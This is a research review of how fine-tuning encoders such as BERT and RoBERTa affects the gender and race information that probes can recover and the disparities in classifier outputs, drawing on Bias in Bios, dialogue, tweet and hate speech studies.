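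The 67.3% of Masoudian and colleagues is 17 points above chance, but only about 6 points above what occupation alone would give, and an occupation classifier has to encode occupation. Orgad and colleagues balanced the genders within each occupation, so their 90.7% and 68.8% need no such adjustment. Their 68.8% is therefore stronger evidence than the similar 67.3% that gender information persists.

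The choice of probe may well have shifted the scores by a few points, but it can't explain why a linear probe predicted gender correctly for nine out of ten biographies while a neural network did little better than guessing on text that apparently also had pronouns. Given enough data, a more flexible probe should recover at least as much gender information as a linear one, but here the linear probes recovered the most and the neural networks the least.

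**Training length.** The table doesn't show whether gender fades further the longer an encoder trains on occupations. The shortest training produced the lowest score, but the rows differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of training length. The epoch counts aren't directly comparable either, because Orgad and colleagues kept the best epoch of ten, which may have been an early one. A proper test would probe a single encoder after every epoch, which none of these experiments did.

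Orgad and colleagues probed biographies from the test set, which the encoder had not seen during fine-tuning, while Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report description lengths for the labels of the training set. An encoder usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so it may group the training vectors more tightly by occupation, with less visible variation of any other kind. Probing those vectors could make the loss of gender information look greater than it is for new biographies.

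### An occupation score of 99.9

The 2021 result is also unusual in that the fine-tuned model's F1 on occupations was 99.9, which probably explains its low gender score. Other researchers report much lower occupation scores. Orgad and colleagues reached an accuracy of 86.1% with RoBERTa-base, Masoudian and colleagues 84.6% with BERT-base, and Prost and colleagues 81.8% with a recurrent network. The difference between F1 and accuracy can't explain a gap this large. Some biographies don't contain enough information for even a fine-tuned model to distinguish, say, a physician from a surgeon.

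*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, which has the same first author, also reports 99.9 for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and for two methods that remove gender information, so the figure isn't a misprint. The opening sentence, which contains the job title, may have remained in the text, or the test biographies may have overlapped with the training ones. The published scores don't show which happened, but the first seems more likely, because a model can learn to copy a job title almost at once, whereas two epochs is very little time to memorize hundreds of thousands of biographies.

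Either way, the task would be much easier than usual, which would also affect what the encoder retains about gender. If the title is in the text, the encoder can give all nurses nearly the same vector and ignore the rest of their biographies. A gender probe would then have little to use besides the occupation. The best guess from occupation alone is right 62.7% of the time, and the measured F1 was 62.3. These figures are close enough to suggest that this encoder retained almost nothing about gender beyond what the occupation implies.

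Comparing F1 with accuracy looks reasonable here, though it normally isn't safe. The follow-up paper reports gender F1 as points above the majority baseline, 45.2 before fine-tuning and 8.3 after. Adding the 53.9% that comes from always guessing the more common gender gives 99.1 and 62.2, almost exactly the 2021 scores. The baseline is 53.9 if F1 pools all the predictions for both genders, which makes it equal to accuracy.

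The near-perfect occupation score also limits what we can learn about bias from this experiment. In the follow-up paper, the root mean square of the TPR gaps across occupations is 0.169 for the pre-trained encoder and 0.001 for the fine-tuned one. A classifier that makes almost no mistakes has few errors that could be distributed unequally between women and men, so a gap of 0.001 on this version of the task doesn't indicate how a classifier with 85% accuracy would treat them.

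Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state no unit for the description lengths. Thousands of bits is a sensible reading because it makes the values before fine-tuning plausible. In the follow-up paper, the value for gender before fine-tuning is 27.6, or roughly 0.1 bits per label, which is about right for a probe that is 99% accurate. After fine-tuning, it is 448.9. Sending the gender of everyone in Bias in Bios without any representation would take about 397 thousand bits, and the training set is only part of that. The probe therefore did worse than no probe, as in the 2021 paper, probably because of the overconfidence described earlier. The increase confirms that gender became harder to read, but the sixteenfold ratio doesn't measure how much harder.

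### How far "suppressed" is the right word

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar write that fine-tuning "may actively suppress the encoding of gender information". The evidence supports this if "suppress" means that gender becomes harder to extract. The drop appears in BERT and RoBERTa, with linear and non-linear probes, and in work by three separate groups. But the evidence from ordinary biographies suggests that gender information is weakened, not removed or made too faint to matter. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa of Orgad and colleagues, a linear probe was wrong about gender in roughly one in 11 biographies, compared with perhaps one in 50 or 100 before fine-tuning. A linear classification head could therefore still extract most people's gender from the encoder. The only result that looks like near-complete suppression comes from the experiment with the implausible occupation score.

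It is also doubtful that fine-tuning "actively" removes gender information. The training loss depends on the representation h only through the 28 occupation scores, which the head computes from at most 28 of the 768 directions in which h can vary. Gender information in the other 740 doesn't affect the loss, so deleting it wouldn't lower the loss. Within the 28, a little gender information may even lower the loss, because gender is correlated with occupation. The drop in gender information looks more like a side effect of rearranging the vectors around occupations, which makes differences that don't help with that smaller or harder to separate from everything else.

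If so, the size of the drop should depend on the training data as well as on the task, and it does. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the same 28 occupations with four versions of the data:

| Training data | Compression of gender |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 10.12 |
| Original biographies | 4.12 |
| Biographies discarded until each occupation has equal numbers of women and men | 3.57 |
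| Biographies of the rarer gender repeated until the numbers are equal | 8.52 |
| Scrubbed biographies | 1.70 |

Repeating biographies in the training data left gender almost as easy to extract as before fine-tuning, even though the model predicted occupations about as accurately as with the original data (85.2% against 86.1%). An encoder can therefore become good at predicting occupations without losing much of its gender information. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training repeatedly on the same few examples of an under-represented gender makes the model more likely to learn correlations with gender.

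It is too early to say whether fine-tuning suppresses gender information in scrubbed biographies. The scores of 66% to 69% all come from encoders that had already learned the task, and neither Masoudian and colleagues nor Prost and colleagues report a probe's score on the same texts beforehand. If a probe on pre-trained BERT would have scored 85%, fine-tuning removed a good deal of the information, but if it would have scored 70%, fine-tuning removed almost none and the scrubbing explains the low scores.

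## What do models that were never pre-trained show?

Fine-tuning on occupations makes gender harder to read from an encoder. The occupation task itself could cause this, or fine-tuning might remove gender information that came from pre-training. An encoder that starts from random weights can help separate these explanations, because it holds nothing from pre-training. Similarly, if a classifier without pre-training has as large an output disparity between women and men as a pre-trained one, the disparity can arise without pre-training.

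### Two starting points, with and without task training

| | Before training on the task | After training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-trained weights** | pre-trained encoder | fine-tuned encoder |
| **Random weights** | untrained baseline | never-pre-trained model |

Models in the same row have the same starting point, so comparing them shows the effect of task training. The two models in the right-hand column learned the same task from the same examples and differ only in their starting point. A diagonal comparison, such as the never-pre-trained model against the pre-trained encoder, changes both the starting point and the task training, so it can't show which one mattered.

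Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured gender information in all four cells but did not measure output disparities. Steed and colleagues measured output disparities in the right-hand column but didn't probe the encoders for gender.

### Why the untrained baseline is not zero

Random weights transform a text but preserve information about its words. Even an untrained BERT gives "she" and "he" different vectors, and each layer roughly averages the tokens' vectors. If "she" appears three times in a biography of 72 tokens, it supplies about 4% of that average, and a probe trained on thousands of examples can learn to distinguish it from "he".

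Experiments on grammar support this account. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that probes on two randomly initialized encoders did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer, but far worse than probes on the trained versions. The probes on the untrained encoders relied mostly on which words were present and hardly at all on word order. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) cites a finding by Zhang and Bowman that it was easier to identify which word a vector came from in untrained recurrent networks than in trained ones.

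Code length is a better guide than accuracy in many such cases. Voita and Titov found a large difference in code length between trained and random encoders on linguistic tasks. Code length helps less with gender in ordinary biographies, where a single pronoun usually reveals the person's gender. Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 5.61 in an untrained RoBERTa, which corresponds to a probe accuracy between 87% and 97%, depending on assumptions about confidence and units. An encoder can therefore have lower compression than its untrained baseline and still reveal most people's gender.

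This also complicates Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's definition of bias as compression well above the untrained baseline. Compression in the middle layers of their pre-trained encoders was below that baseline, so those layers are unbiased by that definition, even if a probe could still identify gender in most biographies.

Comparing two separate scores has another weakness. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on both the untrained baseline and a fine-tuned encoder, but makes its mistakes on different people. The scores don't differ, even though the probe on the fine-tuned encoder correctly predicts the gender of some people whom the baseline probe gets wrong. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring what a representation adds to a baseline instead. Using context-free word vectors as the baseline, they found that properties such as part of speech were accessible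 in deeper layers than researchers had thought. The same method would suit gender, with the untrained encoder as the baseline.

### Does the occupation task suppress gender?

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained copies of BERT and RoBERTa on occupations without pre-training them first. These copies had lower gender compression than the pre-trained encoders, and in many cases the fine-tuned encoders had even lower compression. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar see both results as signs that the task itself suppresses gender information.

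The low compression in the copies is weak evidence for this, because it comes from a diagonal comparison. The copies never had the gender information that pre-training adds, so they would have stayed at the level of the untrained baseline even if occupation training had no effect on gender. In the last layer of Orgad and colleagues' RoBERTa, that baseline was well below the pre-trained encoder. Showing that the task suppresses gender in a network without pre-training would require comparing the copies with the untrained baseline, a comparison Zakizadeh and Pilehvar don't discuss.

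The more informative finding is that the fine-tuned encoders often ended with less gender information in their last layer than the copies, even though they started with more. Both were trained on the same task and data for the same number of epochs. Whatever gender information remains after fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to be just left over from pre-training.

It still doesn't follow that the task suppresses gender. The copies may have kept more gender information because they learned the task less well. A pre-trained encoder needs few examples to connect "patient support" with nursing, whereas a random one has to start with cues from single words, and pronouns are frequent and correlated with occupation. The copies may also have stayed closer to their random starting point after five epochs, and so kept more of the gender information that random layers pass on.

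A low probe score can mean that a network never learned the property being probed. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe for tense was still 82.8% accurate on one of the encoders trained on this data, compared with 82.9% for the same type of encoder trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. So an encoder doesn't necessarily lose a property just because the property doesn't help with its task.

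In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues replaced the network's pre-trained word vectors with random ones and trained it on the full task. Probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%. Task training was the same in both cases, so the drop came from the lack of pre-training.

These encoders were older designs, either sums of word vectors or recurrent networks. The probing data also used different key words in the training and test sets, so the probe could succeed only if the encoder gave different past-tense verbs similar vectors. Gender is easier to detect in ordinary biographies because "she" and "he" keep recurring. Weaker features therefore more plausibly explain low scores on scrubbed text, where a probe has to generalize from words such as "husband" and "midwife", than low scores on text with pronouns.

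BERT-base has 110 million weights and Bias in Bios has fewer than 400,000 biographies, so a network without pre-training could overfit by memorizing many of the training labels. Gender would then seem harder to detect in the training biographies than in new ones. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar don't specify which set they probed or report how accurately the copies predicted occupations. Steed and colleagues' never-pre-trained RoBERTa predicted occupations correctly about 80.4% of the time, so severe overfitting isn't inevitable.

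Zakizadeh and Pilehvar do not describe a run with shuffled labels. Assigning the occupations to biographies at random would put the encoder through the same number of updates without teaching it anything useful about occupations. An equally large drop in gender information would then suggest that training in general causes the loss, while a much smaller drop would support their interpretation.

A variant is to shuffle the labels separately among women and among men. Gender would still predict the labels, because the mix of occupations differs between women and men, but the rest of the text would not. If encoders keep whatever helps with the task, gender should become easier to extract in this run. Probing for something unrelated to gender or occupation would also help test whether fine-tuning weakens unused information in general.

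### Similar disparities without pre-training

To test whether stereotypes from pre-training persist in the finished classifier, Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on scrubbed biographies and, as a second task, on just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human annotators had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For occupations, they measured disparity as women's true positive rate divided by men's. For toxicity, they looked at 50 identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", and compared the false positive rate for comments that mention a term with the overall rate. (The formula they print counts toxic comments that the classifier misses, but the text describes false alarms throughout.)

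Before fine-tuning, researchers replaced all of the encoder's weights with random ones, added random noise to its word vectors, or applied SentDebias, a method that estimates which directions in the vector space carry gender and subtracts them.

They also measured the encoder's stereotypes before fine-tuning, which they call upstream bias. For occupations, they used sentences such as "she is a nurse" and compared how much the occupation raises the probability of "she" and of "he". For toxicity, they had the model fill in a blank after phrases that combine an identity term with a person, then used a sentiment classifier to score how negative its 20 most likely words were.

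| Encoder before fine-tuning | Accuracy, occupations | Correlation of disparities, occupations | Accuracy, toxicity | Correlation of disparities, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 86.3% | – | 94.3% | – |
| Pre-trained, uniform noise | 82.1% | 0.67 | 93.1% | 0.91 |
| Pre-trained, Gaussian noise | 78.6% | 0.90 | 80.4% | 0.78 |
| Never pre-trained | 80.4% | 0.93 | 67.4% | 0.64 |

The correlations measure how closely each classifier's disparities, by occupation or by term, match those of the ordinary pre-trained classifier. Figures for models that were never pre-trained are averages over ten runs. Without pre-training, RoBERTa's upstream stereotypes did not resemble the original ones (a correlation of −0.08 for occupations), yet after fine-tuning its disparities followed almost the same pattern as the pre-trained classifier's. SentDebias also made little difference. Even at 50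 times the usual strength, the correlation was 0.96, and the classifier still recognized male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones.

A correlation of 0.93 means that the two classifiers' disparities follow a similar pattern, but they may differ in size. If one classifier's log ratios were all half as large as the other's, the correlation would be 1. A few occupations with extreme values can also largely determine the correlation. Steed and colleagues therefore report a rank correlation too, which was 0.74 for occupations. This means that for about 87% of pairs of occupations, the two classifiers agree on which has the higher ratio. For toxicity, the rank correlation was 0.39, which means they agree on about 70% of pairs.

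The toxicity result is harder to interpret because the never-pre-trained classifier was much worse at the task. Steed and colleagues note that the median disparity fell modestly without pre-training, but the largest disparities, such as the one for "gay", did not shrink and may have grown. It would have helped to know how closely two ordinary classifiers with different random seeds agree. In the occupation task, uniform noise disturbed the pattern more than skipping pre-training did, which is hard to explain if all the differences in the table reflect what the encoders learned before fine-tuning.

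### How much the fine-tuning data explain

Upstream and downstream bias were correlated in the ordinary RoBERTa, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues suspected that both reflect the same patterns in society, which appear in the pre-training text and in the fine-tuning data. For occupations they estimated

log(TPR women / TPR men) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of women in the occupation + controls,

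where the share of women comes from the fine-tuning data. If stereotypes carry over from pre-training, β₁ should be positive and large.

For the unmodified RoBERTa, the regression without the share of women gave a β₁ of 0.043, and upstream bias accounted for 3% of the variation in disparities. With the share of women included, the regression accounted for 50%, β₂ was 0.485, and β₁ changed sign to −0.068. Among occupations with the same share of women, those that RoBERTa associated more strongly with "she" had slightly lower ratios, the opposite of what inheritance would produce. Across all the tested versions of the pre-trained model, an occupation with 10 percentage points more women had a ratio about 6.5% higher.

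This regression's estimates are less certain than they look, because its 140 observations are 28 occupations repeated across five sentence templates, with the same disparity each time for each occupation. The share of women among surgeons in Bias in Bios also presumably resembles how the pre-training text portrays surgeons, so β₂ could absorb part of the influence of pre-training. The never-pre-trained classifiers are better evidence on this point, because they can only have learned the pattern from the fine-tuning data.

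For toxicity, Steed and colleagues also conclude that the fine-tuning data matter more, but their results are more mixed. In the unmodified RoBERTa, the coefficient on upstream bias was 0.569 without controls and 0.591 after controlling for each term's frequency and the share of its mentions that were toxic. The fine-tuning data explained additional variation but, unlike for occupations, did not account for the link with pre-training. A different measure of upstream bias had a weaker link, with a coefficient that fell from 0.399 to 0.292 after adding controls and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It seems likely that some bias carries over from pre-training in this task.

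### Removing the evidence from the fine-tuning data

If the fine-tuning data produce the disparities, changing the data should change them. In the toxicity task, Steed and colleagues removed comments that mention the identity terms and compared the resulting disparities with those of the ordinary pre-trained classifier:

| Comments removed before fine-tuning | Correlation, pre-trained | Correlation, never pre-trained |
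|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments with an identity term | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All comments with an identity term | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The pre-trained classifier kept nearly the same pattern when it had seen none of the identity terms during fine-tuning. It labelled the one-word text "gay" as toxic. The never-pre-trained classifier lost the pattern, as expected, because a word that never appears in training keeps its random vector. A small number of mentions in the training data brought the pattern back.

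This experiment changes what we can conclude from the 0.93 for occupations. A classifier that was never pre-trained still had the usual disparities, so the fine-tuning data are enough to produce them. Pre-training may still contribute in an ordinary classifier, because either source might be enough by itself. In the toxicity task, pre-training was enough once the researchers had removed the other source.

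*From Global to Local* (2025), which studies how social bias transfers in the image and text encoder CLIP, notes the same tension in this work. The fine-tuning data appear to determine the disparities, yet changing those data only had an effect in models without pre-training. Rebalancing the biographies by gender likewise changed little in the pre-trained RoBERTa.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, suggest that the interventions on the biographies missed the relevant words. They repeated much of the design with BERT-base, including five never-pre-trained runs, and also found that the fine-tuning data predict disparities better than upstream bias does. They then removed from the biographies the 75 words whose BERT vectors were closest to those of "he" and "she", and fine-tuned again. Disparities fell for every occupation in the pre-trained BERT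 and were close to zero in the never-pre-trained version.

Baksi and colleagues present these results mainly as plots and don't report how the removal affected accuracy, so it is unclear how well the never-pre-trained BERT could still do the task. The remaining disparity in the pre-trained version could come from stereotypes it learned during pre-training. It could also come from the biographies used for fine-tuning, with pre-training making the model better at detecting gender in them. A pre-trained encoder can recognize that a rare word resembles "husband" or "sorority", and so pick up gender patterns that a randomly initialized network would miss.

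### When pre-training does leave a mark

The amount of fine-tuning data may explain much of the disagreement about inheritance. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied photographs of celebrities and compared three starting points for an image classifier:

- pre-training to recognize gender, which should encourage a reliance on it
- pre-training on a less gendered attribute, such as wearing a hat
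- random weights

They fine-tuned all the layers to detect attributes such as earrings or bags under the eyes, and measured the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender-trained encoder led to more disparity than the other pre-trained encoder for four of 11 attributes. The choice of encoder mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. The two encoders gave similar disparities from about 512 images onwards for earrings, and from about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The classifier that was never pre-trained was fairer but less accurate until the researchers trained on all of the roughly 130,000 images, when all three models gave similar results.

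Bias in Bios is larger than that, so it isn't surprising that pre-training had little effect on the occupation disparities. More data doesn't always reduce the effect of the starting point, though. Wang and Russakovsky made a version of another image dataset that was heavily skewed by gender, and there the effect grew when they went from 1,000 to 10,000 images. They suggest that the skew was so strong that relying on gender still helped the model.

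Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning a less biased encoder can produce a less biased classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with a bias-reducing method, replaced the classification head with a randomly initialized one, and fine-tuned again without any such method. In the simplest case, they split a hate speech dataset in two and used one half for each stage. They measured bias by summing the absolute differences between the false positive rate for each identity term and the overall rate. The total was 21.5 with no first stage, 17.7 with an ordinary first stage, and 10.0 with a bias-reducing one.

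The benefit was less certain when the two stages used different datasets. In the transfer from posts on a white supremacist forum to posts on the social network Gab, the corresponding figures were 20.0, 14.0 and 12.2, the last with a standard deviation of 3.3. Most of the improvement came from the additional training, whether or not it included bias reduction. Freezing the encoder in the second stage, which should preserve its advantage, lowered disparity in one of three transfers and raised it in the other two.

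This doesn't necessarily contradict Steed and colleagues, who consider their results broadly consistent with it. SentDebias subtracts a few directions from the encoder's output, and fine-tuning can easily work around that. Jin and colleagues trained the encoder not to rely on identity terms while it was learning to detect hate speech, and their measurements suggest this also made the reliance slower to return.

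More recent work studies large language models adapted with a prompt instead of further training. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four such models with 7 to 70 billion weights on sentences where a pronoun could refer to one of two occupations. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it with a male pronoun than with a female one, first from the model's raw word probabilities and then with a task prompt. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

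The result is compatible with the findings for fine-tuned encoders. Prompting doesn't change any weights, so it can't overwrite what the model learned in pre-training. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher even with 20 to 100 examples in the prompt. A network with random weights can't follow a prompt, so there is also no model without pre-training to compare with. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore claim a correlation, not a cause. The size of the bias can also change a lot while the correlation stays high. In Llama 3 70B, the largest model, prompting without examples cut the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, yet the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same.

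### Where the data leave their mark

A classifier that starts from random weights learns its disparities from the task's examples, but those examples shape the encoder and the head together. The outputs can't reveal which part holds what. If W is the head's table of weights and A is any invertible matrix, then

W h = (W A⁻¹)(A h),

so an encoder that produces A h, with a head W A⁻¹, gives exactly the same scores as the original pair. A could shrink the direction that carries gender to a tenth of its size, and the new head would make up for it with weights ten times as large along that direction. Both classifiers would have the same TPR gaps.

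A few of the results do point to the encoder. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment with an identity term, the head had no examples to learn a rule about "gay" in particular from. The pre-trained encoder must have given the word a representation similar to those of toxic comments. Jin and colleagues removed the first head before the second stage began, so only the encoder could carry an effect into that stage.

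One of those effects was harmful. Jin and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to predict occupations on Bias in Bios, then trained it to work out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. The gap in performance between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that go against them was 10.5 points with the occupation training and 8.0 without it. Ordinary occupation training apparently changed the encoder in a way that increased gender bias in a different task. This result comes from a single pair of datasets, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bias ends up in the head.

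Steed and colleagues also repeated their pronoun test on RoBERTa after fine-tuning it to predict occupations. The share of women in an occupation's biographies predicted how strongly the model associated that occupation with "she", but the association before fine-tuning had no detectable effect. The encoder evidently picked up gender associations from the fine-tuning data. This is compatible with a drop in gender information, because the pronoun test measures association bias, not how easily a probe can read one person's gender.

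Zakizadeh and Pilehvar often found less gender information in fine-tuned encoders than in never-pre-trained ones, while Steed and colleagues found a similar pattern of occupation disparities in both kinds of model. If both results held for the same pair of classifiers, the amount of gender information in a classifier's encoder would be a poor guide to the disparity in its predictions. Nobody has measured both on the same models, and the two groups used different training settings and probably different versions of the biographies.

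## On which tasks does fine-tuning keep or add demographic information, and why?

Fine-tuning an encoder to predict occupations removes much of the gender information that a probe could detect in it. On other tasks, fine-tuning can leave demographic information in place or make it easier for a probe to detect.

### Falls in dialogue, rises in tweets

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they used the same encoder and the same kind of probe throughout. Besides the biographies, they fine-tuned BERT on five sets of dialogue and two sets of tweets. On the dialogue, BERT classified sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and the probe predicted the gender of the person under discussion. On the tweets, one task was sentiment and the other was mention detection, in which BERT predicted whether a tweet had mentioned another user after the researchers deleted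 any usernames. The probe for both tweet tasks predicted a characteristic of the author.

| Texts | Task | Attribute | Probe F1 before | Probe F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funpedia (dialogue) | sentiment | gender | 56.8 | 51.0 |
| Wizard (dialogue) | sentiment | gender | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| ConvAI2 (dialogue) | sentiment | gender | 80.3 | 72.8 |
| LIGHT (dialogue) | sentiment | gender | 78.6 | 75.3 |
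| OpenSub (dialogue) | sentiment | gender | 72.3 | 70.2 |
| DIAL (tweets) | sentiment | race | 74.3 | 81.7 |
| PAN16 (tweets) | mention | gender | 60.9 | 68.6 |
| PAN16 (tweets) | mention | age | 57.7 | 59.0 |

Chance is 33.3 for Funpedia, which has three gender categories, and 50 for the others. Description length is greater when an attribute is harder to read. It moved in the opposite direction to F1 in all eight rows, so the two measures agree.

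Some of these changes are weak evidence. The largest fall, on Wizard, comes from a test set of only about 100 texts. The 1.3-point rise for age is too small to mean much, because the probe's F1 varies far more than that between experiments. In a separate run on tweets with both age and gender labels, its F1 for age after fine-tuning was 66.5 instead of 59.0. The rises for race and gender are harder to dismiss, since each is over 7 points on a test set of thousands of tweets.

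### What training does to the vectors

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. If the representation h could move freely, the step that lowers this loss fastest would be in the direction

w(y) − Σ p(k) w(k),

where w(k) is the head's row of weights for class k and the sum runs over all classes. For a nurse's biography, this raises the nurse score relative to the others. The push is strong when the model is wrong and almost disappears when p(nurse) is close to 1, because the two terms then cancel. If male nurses start with lower nurse scores than female ones, they get larger pushes and catch up. Differences among nurses therefore tend to shrink compared with the differences between nurses and everyone else.

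Fine-tuning an encoder to separate classes can preserve a demographic attribute that predicts the label. If most nurses in the training data are women and most surgeons are men, separating the representations of nurses and surgeons also separates those of women and men, on average. On this simple account, training weakens information unrelated to the label and keeps or sharpens information correlated with it.

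In the extreme case, all examples of a class end up with the same vector. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes this "variability collapse" as part of neural collapse, a wider pattern, and defines it as the variance within each class vanishing as training proceeds. After a complete collapse, no probe could distinguish female nurses from male ones, and the only gender information left would be what the occupation itself implies. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) cites evidence that collapse can destroy information that other tasks need, and predicting gender is, in effect, another task.

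Shrinking a difference doesn't necessarily hide it from a probe, though. Suppose the women and men in one class are 2 units apart on average and everything else about them varies with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe is then right 84% of the time. If training shrinks both numbers tenfold, the probe can multiply its weights by ten and be just as accurate. If the gender difference shrinks tenfold but the other variation only halves, accuracy drops to 58%. To hide an attribute, training has to shrink it more than the rest of the variation, or make it so small that a probe needs far more examples to find it.

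Collapse is also far from complete in ordinary fine-tuning. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) proves that it happens in a simplified model where each example's vector can take any value, and confirms it in image classifiers after 1,000 epochs. Fine-tuning usually takes 1 to 15 epochs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them while BERT-base was being fine-tuned. The ratio fell during the first few epochs, then levelled off, and didn't approach zero even after three times the usual training.

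Harder tasks leave more variation. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio is around 0.0001 for recognizing handwritten digits but above 1 for a difficult set of photographs. This fits the occupation results, where the only encoder that lost nearly all of its gender information was also the only one with a nearly perfect occupation score. Partial collapse could also explain the modest falls in gender information on the dialogue task. A rule-based program assigned the sentiment labels there, and its rules should not depend on the gender of the person being discussed.

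Even a complete collapse on the training data would not guarantee equal treatment. *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification* (2024) considers a group whose illnesses doctors often miss, so some of its sick patients are labelled "healthy". Early in training, the model places these patients' vectors near those of other sick patients, whose images look similar. Later it moves them to the average vector of the "healthy" class to fit their labels. The training vectors then look perfectly collapsed, but accuracy on correctly labelled patients gets worse.

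### Tweets in which race doesn't predict the label

On the simple account, demographic information should fall for the tweets, because the demographic attributes were not correlated with the task labels. The setup comes from Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), which balanced the data so that each task label had equal numbers of tweets from both groups. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prepared their tweets with the same code and describe their datasets as balanced.

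Elazar and Goldberg were among the first to show that text classifiers carry demographic information their tasks don't need. They trained a recurrent network on sentiment or mention detection and probed its output for the author's race, gender or age. They repeated the experiment with an artificial correlation between task label and demographic group, for example by drawing 80% of the positive tweets from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other. They always trained and tested the probe on balanced data, so it could not succeed by detecting the task label.

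| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, balanced task data | Probe accuracy, 80/20 task data | Accuracy when trained directly on the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 59.7% | 64.8% |

Adding the correlation made race much easier to read after sentiment training, as the simple account predicts, but it had almost no effect on age. The balanced results all exceed 50%, so the network can contain demographic information even when that information isn't correlated with the label. These results don't show whether training added any of it, because Elazar and Goldberg report no score for the same network before training.

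A statistical method inferred the "race" labels from the words in each tweet and its author's location. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes these labels as dialect-based proxies rather than self-reported race. The probes therefore detect whether a tweet looks like African-American or Standard American English.

Dialect could help an encoder predict sentiment even though dialect alone doesn't predict it. Suppose that, among tweets containing a certain word, 80% of one group's have a positive emoji and 20% of the other's do. If both groups use the word equally often, half of these tweets are positive overall, so the word alone doesn't predict sentiment. An encoder that also detects dialect can predict the sentiment of these tweets with 80% accuracy.

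Dialect seems to be useful for predicting sentiment, while mention detection can apparently do without either race or gender. The evidence comes from two studies that trained encoders with a penalty for making race or gender predictable. In a recurrent network, the penalty cut a probe's accuracy on race by about 8 points in both tasks. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%, whereas mention accuracy stayed about the same, at 81.2% and 81.5%. In BERT, suppressing race lowered sentiment F1 from 76.9 to 72.9, and suppressing gender did not affect mention detection.

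Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, however, because race was easier to predict from the recurrent network after training on mention detection than after training on sentiment. The words that distinguish a conversation from an announcement may also differ between dialects. An encoder that represents those words well for mention detection would then also contain information that helps predict race.

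The rise in BERT could also come from adapting to tweets in general. BERT was pre-trained on Wikipedia and books, and before fine-tuning, a probe could predict sentiment from its representations of tweets with an F1 of only 63.9. Training on tweets may make the classification marker's vector better reflect slang and spelling, which then reveal dialect and perhaps gender. One could test this by continuing BERT's pre-training on the same tweets, without task labels, and probing again. If race became as readable as it does after fine-tuning, the sentiment task would not be the cause.

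*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) suggests another mechanism, based on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In all 12 pairings of a dataset and a model, fine-tuning increased the measured share of subject identity in the representations by 10 to 63 percentage points. The corresponding measure for the task label rose by at most 8.4 points and sometimes fell. The paper interprets this as fine-tuning with a randomly initialized head strengthening whatever already varies most in the pre-trained representations, whether or not it relates to the label. Identity is not a protected attribute, but fine-tuning could also strengthen user identity on PAN16, which contains tweets from only 436 users. If the same users appear in the training and test tweets, a probe could learn their habits and use them to infer gender.

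### A hate speech detector that reveals dialect

Masoudian and colleagues found much more demographic information in hate speech detectors. After 15 epochs of fine-tuning, their probes predicted the race attribute with a balanced accuracy of 92.9% for BERT-base and 93.2% for RoBERTa-base. They had removed explicit indicators of race from the tweets beforehand. They don't report how well the probes did before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether training preserved, added or reduced this information.

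Race information may have stayed in the encoders partly because it correlated with the label, if annotators marked tweets in African American English as hateful or abusive more often than others. But the detectors didn't need all of this information. Adding a penalty on variation within each class lowered race accuracy in BERT to 66.7% without making the detector less accurate. Ordinary training had evidently left a lot of variation that made no difference to the task, which is consistent with incomplete collapse.

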